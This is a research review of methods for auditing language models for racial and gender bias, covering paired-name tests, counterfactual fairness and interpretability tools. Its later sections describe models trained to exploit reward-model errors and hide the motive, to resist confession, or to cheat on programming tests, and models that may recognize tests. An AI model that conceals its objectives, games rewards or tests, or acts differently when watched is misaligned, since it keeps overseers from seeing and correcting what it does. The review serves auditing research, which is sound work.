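Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers for 6,006 real job postings. Each posting had four pairs of applicants, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

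Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The table shows nine of the models:

| Model | Release | Gap in favor of white names (points) | Only white-named accepted | Only Black-named accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 | 953 | 443 |
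| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | 428 | 467 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

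Every model released since 2024 either favored Black names or showed no clear gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that further training first overcorrected a bias learned from ordinary text and then moved models toward neutrality. The evidence for a reversal is limited because the study includes only one model from 2023. The evidence for a later move toward neutrality is weaker still, because OpenAI's models fit that pattern but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest gap in favor of Black names.

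These gaps are too small for most outcome audits to detect. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of white-named applicants and 90% of Black-named ones, an impact ratio of 0.98. A small average gap can also hide many differences within individual pairs. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), favoring each applicant almost equally often. Some of these differences were probably noise, since hosted models don't always repeat their answers even with randomness set to zero. Others may have been reactions to particular names that canceled out.

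### A search for a reversal

Martin Lukk proposed that audits reach different results partly because they use different question formats. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models with fictitious requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models favored minority claimants when they rated one request at a time, but placed some groups lower when they ranked several side by side.

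Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In each field they used 12 applications and submitted each one under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications at once.

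This gave 36 planned comparisons by race and gender. If names had no effect, we would still expect about two of 36 tests to look significant at the usual 5% level, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. The largest hints of a difference were in the ratings, where Black-named applicants scored about 0.05 points higher than white-named ones in both hiring and lending. This is in the same direction as Lukk's result for ratings and about half the size.

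A study can also find no effect because it isn't sensitive enough. To test for this, the researchers planted disparities in the triage rankings and measured how much of each they recovered. They recovered 0.48 standard deviations of a planted 0.50, and 0.19 of a planted 0.25. For a planted 0.10 they recovered 0.08, but the margin of error included zero. Lukk's effects were smaller than that, so this test can't show that the study would have detected them.

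Vohra and Ravikiran collected extra data after seeing their first results, and these data provided stronger evidence. Any penalty for Black names in the hiring rankings was probably below 0.052 positions, less than the largest ranking penalty Lukk had reported (0.067 positions, for Asian names). A penalty of that size remains possible in lending and triage.

Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The study was too imprecise to establish which effect was larger. An auditor who always listed the white-named candidate first could therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of race.

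Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar mistake in their own work. In a test of reworded instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The test schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01.

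### Tests that models recognize

Some of the rankings contained one application repeated under four names. The models tied all four every time, which could mean that they had no preference or that they recognized a test and hid their preference. But they also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighborhood differed. Since the instructions allowed ties, these results show little about whether the models discriminate by race.

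The researchers showed each model the requests it had received earlier and asked what each request was for. With multiple-choice answers, the models identified every transparent test as a test of fairness or bias. When they answered in their own words, they identified 89% of them. For disguised tests, which mixed stronger and weaker applications, the figures were 70% with multiple choice and 2% in the models' own words. The 70% is misleading because the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of mixed sets that contained no demographic comparison, so offering that answer seems to have suggested it.

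The disguise therefore probably worked, although a model may suspect a test without saying so in writing, as Anthropic's readings of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states suggested. In Lukk's study, models dividing $10,000 among claimants produced racial disparities of about $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. The models might have recognized the transparent tests and adjusted their answers, but a simpler explanation is that they split the money more equally because the requests were identical.

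### Salaries and pain

Two studies from November 2026 used more detailed materials. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills. Five models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary for each version. In both roles, every model estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions.

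However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The male ones used words such as "decisive" and the female ones used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues separated the two influences with 300 résumés, pairing each kind of name with each kind of wording. With DeepSeek as the ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by 1.47% and the male-coded wording raised it by 1.03%, which together make up the full gap of 2.50%. With GPT-4o-mini, the wording also raised the salary by 1.03%, but the male name, title and pronouns appeared to lower it by 0.41%, a difference small enough to be chance.

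In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations. They stated the patient's race and sex or signaled them with a name, and compared each patient with a white man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after a correction across the whole study. Six were significant after a less strict correction within one configuration, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered that patient opioids more often. On the cases written by clinicians, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, so a modest difference there remains possible.

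The study also shows how easily an audit can go wrong. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so the test would have found no bias in them even if they were biased. Another model, ministral-3, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of runs on the same prompt, so an auditor with only one run per patient could easily have mistaken noise for bias. Young and Matthews reduced this problem by using the same random seed for both patients in a comparison, where the model allowed it.

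A third model, gemma3, rated nearly every group's pain slightly higher than white men's when only names signaled identity. Most of that difference came from one of the two white male names. The model rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than "Greg Baker's", but only 0.010 points higher than "Todd Walsh's".

### What could reconcile the results

Some of the conflicts disappear when we compare what the auditors asked. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men, by 1.85 points, but in Keita and colleagues' study it estimated higher salaries for the male résumés. The crossed experiment suggests that this salary gap came from the wording, not the names. Estimating salaries is also a different task from choosing whom to interview. A model that accurately predicted what employers pay would reproduce existing pay gaps, even if it showed no bias in choosing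 candidates.

The result of a paired test also depends on how many applications are borderline, because a name can change a yes to a no only in those cases. Vohra and Ravikiran used just 12 résumés, and perhaps few were borderline. Their five models together accepted Black-named applicants 0.2 points less often than white-named ones, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, favored Black names by 1.04 points on Gao and colleagues' much larger set of postings.

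Gaps can also depend on the wording of the job posting. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates whose gender or race was stated outright. Postings with words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and postings that stressed "cultural fit" lowered non-white candidates' scores. Most of Gao and colleagues' models showed gaps in the opposite direction. The gender result is harder to interpret because the job titles changed along with the wording.

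Together, the studies don't support a general claim that language models discriminate against Black applicants or women, or a general claim that they don't. Most of the measured differences are small, and their direction depends on the model and the task. An employer that wants to know whether its own system discriminates has to test that system with the instructions it really uses and résumés like the ones the employer receives.

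### Realistic context and internal edits

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much such details can matter. They gave models real résumés with changed names and instructed them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates to about two percentage points or less. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

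The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the diversity language on Meta's page, which had been the most obvious possible cause. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. Someone who read only that reasoning would have missed the bias that the paired test revealed.

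Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of four open models. For each layer, they averaged the activations on inputs about one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference (after some rescaling) to define a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If those positions are 3 and 5, the edit moves every activation to 4 along this direction and leaves the rest of it alone. Later layers can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

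The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. It did little other damage in most of the models. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

A paired test shows that the name changed the decision. The edit adds that much of this effect passed through activations along the race and gender directions. This also helps explain a second experiment, in which the researchers removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges differ in prestige and in other ways, but an edit based on race in unrelated, invented scenarios reduced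 this gap as well. That suggests that the models were reacting to race. (The plaintiffs in the Workday case allege a bias in the other direction, and Workday's tools weren't part of this study.)

The experiment doesn't show where the effect arises, because the edit applied to every token at every layer. The directions may also include traits that correlate with race in the invented scenarios. Karvonen and Marks report that other researchers' earlier attempt only halved the bias in two small models and worked poorly with new prompt formats, so an employer would need to test such an edit on its own prompts. *Fairness Pruning* uses pairs of nearly identical prompts to find individual neurons that respond differently to demographic cues, but these differences are still only associations.

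### Counterfactual fairness

Changing a name leaves the rest of the résumé as it was, including anything that the applicant's sex may have influenced. A broader definition counts those influences too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, for every decision y and every other group a′,

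P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here A is the protected attribute, X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the model's decision. U stands for background circumstances that the attribute doesn't affect. The arrow means that the tester sets the attribute to a value and recalculates whatever depends on it. This is Pearl's three-step method for counterfactuals, applied to the person's sex or race.

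Suppose the applicant took her two-year career gap after having a child, and the tester builds a causal model in which a man in the same circumstances would have taken two months. Changing only her name leaves the gap in place and the rating at 2, so the decision passes the paired test. Changing her sex in the causal model also shortens the gap, which raises the rating to 3, so the decision isn't counterfactually fair.

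That verdict depends on the assumption about fathers. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that testers must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) treats this as an advantage, because a causal model makes its assumptions explicit. Critics can then check some of them, for example by looking up how much leave fathers take. But data can't determine whether it is unfair for an employer to consider the gap at all.

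### Can sex or race change by itself?

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the causal model in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Such a model treats sex as a trait a person has independently of society, and things like career gaps as its effects. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex *is* as a social category. Being a woman in a particular society partly means facing certain expectations, including about who looks after children. If so, nobody can switch the applicant's sex and hold its social meaning fixed, because the two are not separate.

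The objection also applies to deciding what else to change along with the name. Changing only the name may create a strange applicant, such as a Greg who took maternity leave, but if the leave is changed too, the applications differ in more than the name. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding which differences an employer may legitimately consider, which is the question the test was supposed to help answer.

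The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that many experiments on discrimination manipulate a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself. An auditor can change a name without taking a position on whether race alone could be changed, and the result shows how the employer or model responds to that signal.

This reply seems right for correspondence audits. It doesn't defend counterfactual fairness, which requires a claim about what the applicant's whole history would have been. It also narrows what an audit can show. If a model gives Emily and Greg the same rating, it doesn't respond to that difference in names, but it may still treat women worse in other ways.

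The same problem is harder to avoid when there is no name to edit. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) test whether diagnostic models respond to a patient's race in chest X-rays. They use an image generator to redraw each X-ray as if the patient's self-reported race were different, a change they describe as purely computational. The test assumes that the generator can separate race from anatomy and disease. On artificial data with known answers, the test identified 96.1% of biased models but wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones.

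### What a name carries and what it leaves out

A name is an imprecise signal of race. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that names also convey education, income and citizenship. If a model gives lower ratings to a Black-sounding name that is common among poorer families, it may be responding to race, class or both. An auditor can test this by including names that suggest different class backgrounds within each racial group. Using several names per group without regard to class doesn't solve the problem, because the names for one group may all suggest a similar class background.

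Paired tests can give different results depending on how they signal the user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models. They used a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label to signal that the user was Black or white. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favorable answers than white users with some of these cues and less favorable answers with others.

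They also measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue. Changes for the same group under different kinds of cue had an average correlation of 0.66, while changes for Black and white users under the same kind of cue had a correlation of 0.98. Part of this difference is probably due to the format, because the name appeared in a note about the user, and adding such a note could change the answers whatever name it contained. Still, an auditor who tested only names would have learned little about how these models respond to dialect.

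A résumé may also contain several signals of the same trait. If it mentions maternity leave, the model can infer the applicant's sex whether the name is Emily or Greg. If either signal alone is enough to lower the rating, changing only the name won't reveal the effect, and the auditor would have to relabel the leave as well.

A model can also disadvantage a group through a proxy, without responding to any sign of who belongs to the group. If the model takes a point off for career gaps but ignores names, swapping names changes none of the ratings, even if all the applicants with gaps are women. To find the cause, the auditor could fill the gaps on the same résumés, under both men's and women's names, and count how many more women reach a rating of 4 than before.

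## Comparing the methods where the cause is known

Many studies test a single explanation method on outputs whose real cause nobody knows. To compare methods, researchers need a model whose behavior they can already explain. They can train a model to behave in a certain way, or experiment on an ordinary model until they know what changes its behavior. They then give different tools to an investigator who doesn't know the cause, and count how often each tool leads to the correct cause. The investigator also has to try without the tool, because a correct answer proves little about the tool if just talking to the model would have been enough.

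In the résumé case, a developer could train a copy of the hiring model to take a point off for career gaps, then ask outside auditors why some of its ratings are so low.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind organized by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the software that grades a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models make 52 systematic errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers then trained Claude to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal why it did so. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

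Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. They had to explain one of its odd behaviors and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by searching the training data and finding the few documents about reward models. The fourth team couldn't search the training data and failed. Access to the model also varied between teams, so this one failure doesn't isolate the effect of having the data.

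The fastest researcher to succeed took 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that led to the documents. The organizers later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's query worked equally well, so this success does not show an advantage for reading internal states.

The autoencoder did have an advantage when an auditor started from the odd behavior. Searching the data for text resembling an omelette recipe with chocolate turned up only other recipes, but the features active while Claude wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The organizers switched those features on and off and showed that they helped cause Claude to add the chocolate. This is the most complete explanation in any of these studies, because it connects particular training documents to an internal feature and then to the output. But it depended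 on an autoencoder trained on those same documents, and an outside auditor may not have them. Anthropic also cautions that real faults may not come from a small set of documents.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting methods exposed the objective in early versions but failed once the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. A public autoencoder that was not trained on the invented documents still had a feature that was active both on those documents and when the model exploited a supposed error. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognized the feature's significance.

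### AuditBench

One model and four teams can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and combined each way with a weaker and a stronger method of training the model not to confess.

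The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times in each configuration and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, since an applicant who received ten possible reasons for a rating wouldn't know which one to contest.

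| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of three prompting tools that the agent ran itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of earlier conversations with an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| The same three prompting tools, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Changing activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only black-box access. The five tools that read or changed a model's internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had taught the behavior through documents and used the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models taught through conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

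One success for the internal tools shows why they should also be compared with prompting. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one of them, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The internal tools were much better than chatting alone, but no better than two of the prompting tools, which found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

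The training method also had a large effect. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviors. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points, and an auditor doesn't know which kind a real model resembles.

### Useful evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason was that the agent sometimes never used the tool, as happened in two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools.

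Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read the automated auditor's records questioned the model about a third as often as agents that only chatted with it, and many used those questions to ask about theories taken from the records. Steering activations toward honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

The agent sometimes missed a behavior even when a tool gave it good evidence. One behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the test cases. The autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and some of the weaker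 tools may do better with a more capable agent.

An investigator can also miss a planted behavior because the model barely shows it. *AuditBench* includes a second set of models based on Qwen3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before using them. A model passed if it showed its behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. The main results above are for the Llama models, all of which showed their behavior more than the original Llama did. Still, it makes sense to check that a planted behavior is present before blaming a tool for missing it.

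### Pando

In *AuditBench*, a tool can help just by prompting the agent to ask better questions, without revealing anything about the model's internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the questions at random in advance.

They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, picking a film or violating a safety policy. Each input had ten fields, and each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. For example, a hiring rule might select anyone with a license and more than five years' experience for an interview, and ignore the other eight fields. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give confident but false explanations that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest weren't trained to explain their decisions.

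The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the model's decisions. It could also see the output of one tool run on the same ten inputs. It then wrote down what it thought the rule was, and a second model used that rule to predict the other 90 decisions. The table shows how often those predictions were right, with a margin of error of about two points:

| Extra information | True explanations | No training in explaining | False explanations |
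|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the most effective method. The two gradient-based methods improved predictions by about three to five points when the model's explanations were missing or false. Autoencoders and circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit in any column.

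Both successful methods need white-box access, but they use it to score the input. Relevance patching refines plain gradients. Zhong and colleagues used 80 of the car-buying models to examine what the scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, a method that translates intermediate activations into likely next words. Which field it was, whether or not the model used it, accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit-lens scores.

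The gradient methods were better at identifying fields than their accuracy figures suggest. Zhong and colleagues also scored the investigator's rules from 0 to 100 on the fields they named, penalizing omissions and wrong additions. For models with no training in explaining, relevance patching raised the average from 61.6 to 78.4. But an investigator who knows that experience matters may still not know whether the cut-off is three years or five. When the rule used four fields, no method predicted more than about 61% of decisions correctly, not far above guessing.

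Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator with the same tools, but this gained only one or two points over relevance patching. The bigger limitation is probably that the investigator couldn't choose its own inputs. An employer who suspects that the hiring model penalizes career gaps would fill the gap on one résumé and run the model again, which would usually tell them more than another random example.

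### Behaviors that nobody planted

When researchers plant a rule in a model, they know exactly what causes the behavior, but real models develop behaviors in less controlled ways. *Would this change your answer?* uses a procedure called CHIVE to find the causes of behaviors that nobody planted by experiment. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most taken from real conversations. An AI model picks out unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt to see which edits change how often the behavior occurs.

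In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30. Most of these errors would not have occurred without the misleading names.

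The study then tested whether tools for reading activations help predict such results. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. From the conversation and edit alone, it rated an edit that worked above one that didn't 81.4% of the time. The tools didn't improve on this. With an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, the figure was between 80.8% and 81.2%. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79.3% to 65.4% when it used the natural-language autoencoder. More tool calls, different settings and a second target model didn't change the conclusion.

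The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Of 479 edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only three. In the résumé case, such descriptions might mention a career gap and a weak application, but the developer would have to guess whether one led to the other.

That guess can be wrong. In one example, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers tend to set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the investigator changed the default, the behavior disappeared. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that the default didn't matter. Without the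 descriptions, it had slightly favored the right answer.

The study also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Their predictions improved a great deal, roughly matching those of Opus 4.8. But when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on the other's record instead of their own, their predictions were just as good. The study found no sign that a model has information about the causes of its own behavior that another model can't learn from the same examples.

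### Where natural-language autoencoders did better

Natural-language autoencoders did not help the predictors in CHIVE, but they had helped in an earlier audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Claude model that exploits reward-model errors and had an AI agent investigate it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoders found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without them succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress, because the human team without training data had failed at a similar task.

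The tool still failed in at least 85% of runs, even with two advantages. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it retained some information from the invented documents, although its own training text didn't include them. The researchers also trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. A version trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

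Plain search was again hard to improve on. Agents often found the invented documents almost immediately when they had only the part of the training data that contained them, and the autoencoder added nothing. They were less successful when they also had the later training data, because they assumed the fault was there and mainly searched that data instead. In that situation, the autoencoder helped them connect an odd habit to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

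*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the tool on several smaller tasks. In one, Qwen3 8B had to infer facts about a text's author, such as their native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations must therefore contain information that Qwen doesn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

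Another task was closer to the applicant's question. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly after seeing a misleading hint, and the researchers removed the hint to find out whether it had caused each wrong answer. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's descriptions whether the hint was the cause. Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder by letting it read several layers and earlier parts of the text, and by rewarding true statements. The new version did better on most tasks but not on this one, and longer training didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

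### Why the tools work in some studies and not others

One possible explanation is that planted behaviors are unusually easy to read. For example, researchers train secret-keeping models to hint at a word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing autoencoders to 12 of these models, and the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used the tool to describe the difference between each secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered most of the words. The secret word appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor who sees it in a description has an obvious clue. There was no such clue for the randomNum error because its cause was an ordinary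 part of the prompt.

But most tools failed to find the rules in *Pando*, even though those were planted too. Every field appeared in every input, whether or not the model used it, so nothing looked out of place. I think whether a behavior involves something out of place matters more than whether anyone planted it. Tools that read activations seem better at revealing a concept that doesn't belong than at showing which of several ordinary features affected an output. The applicant's question is the harder kind. The career gap, the missing license and the note about an earlier application are all in the model's input, so a description that mentions all three doesn't show which of them lowered the rating.

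CHIVE also tested only tools that read activations. It didn't let predictors edit the prompt, because that would have repeated the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. It excluded steering and activation patching because changing the activations could also come close to repeating the experiment. Its negative result therefore doesn't apply to these methods. Some evidence supports them, since switching features on and off confirmed why Claude added chocolate to an omelette. But changing activations toward honesty produced the worst results in *AuditBench*, so an intervention can also mislead an investigator who doesn't know what else it changed.

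People who can run a prompt edit don't need to predict its result, and a full CHIVE investigation cost only about $2 in fees for the investigating model. When behavior depends on something in the prompt, an employer with black-box access can often get a better answer by editing the input than a developer can by reading activations.

Prediction is also only one test of an explanation. A correct explanation may not improve a prediction if the predictor has already guessed the cause, and Opus 4.8 guessed well. Defenders of these tools value them more as a source of hypotheses, so *Would this change your answer?* re-examined four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, including one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. Two older Claude models were given a description of each behavior and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the autoencoder had suggested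 was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. That makes the original discoveries less impressive, although the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have included hints unintentionally.

The tools would be most valuable for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. How well they do on questions with known answers should affect how much auditors trust them on these harder questions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the way these autoencoders are trained can't justify that trust, because a description can be detailed enough to identify an activation but wrong about what the activation does.

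They apply this argument to the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic would also have changed an internal state that merely responded to artificial wording or benchmark formatting, so the experiments don't show that the model's internal state is a belief about being tested.

### No fairness audit in the comparison

None of these studies compares a fairness audit with the other methods on a model whose behavior has a known cause. Only the audits of the Claude model that exploits reward models let investigators search the training data, which was often the quickest way to an answer.

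None of *AuditBench*'s 14 behaviors involves a protected group. In the closest one, the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but one prompting tool revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. A paired test that changed only the user's stated employer would probably have exposed it quickly, but the auditor would first have had to suspect that the employer mattered.

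Karvonen and Marks combined paired tests with edits to activations in their study of hiring models. But nobody had planted the bias they found, so they could not check their explanation against an independently known cause.

Researchers could adapt the design of *Pando* to fill this gap. They could train some hiring models to penalize women directly and others to penalize career gaps, using applicants among whom women have more gaps. An outcome audit should find a disparity in both kinds of model, but a paired test should find one only in the models that penalize women directly. Giving the same models to investigators with gradients, autoencoders or the training data would show which of these methods can also distinguish the two causes, and how often each method identifies the wrong cause.
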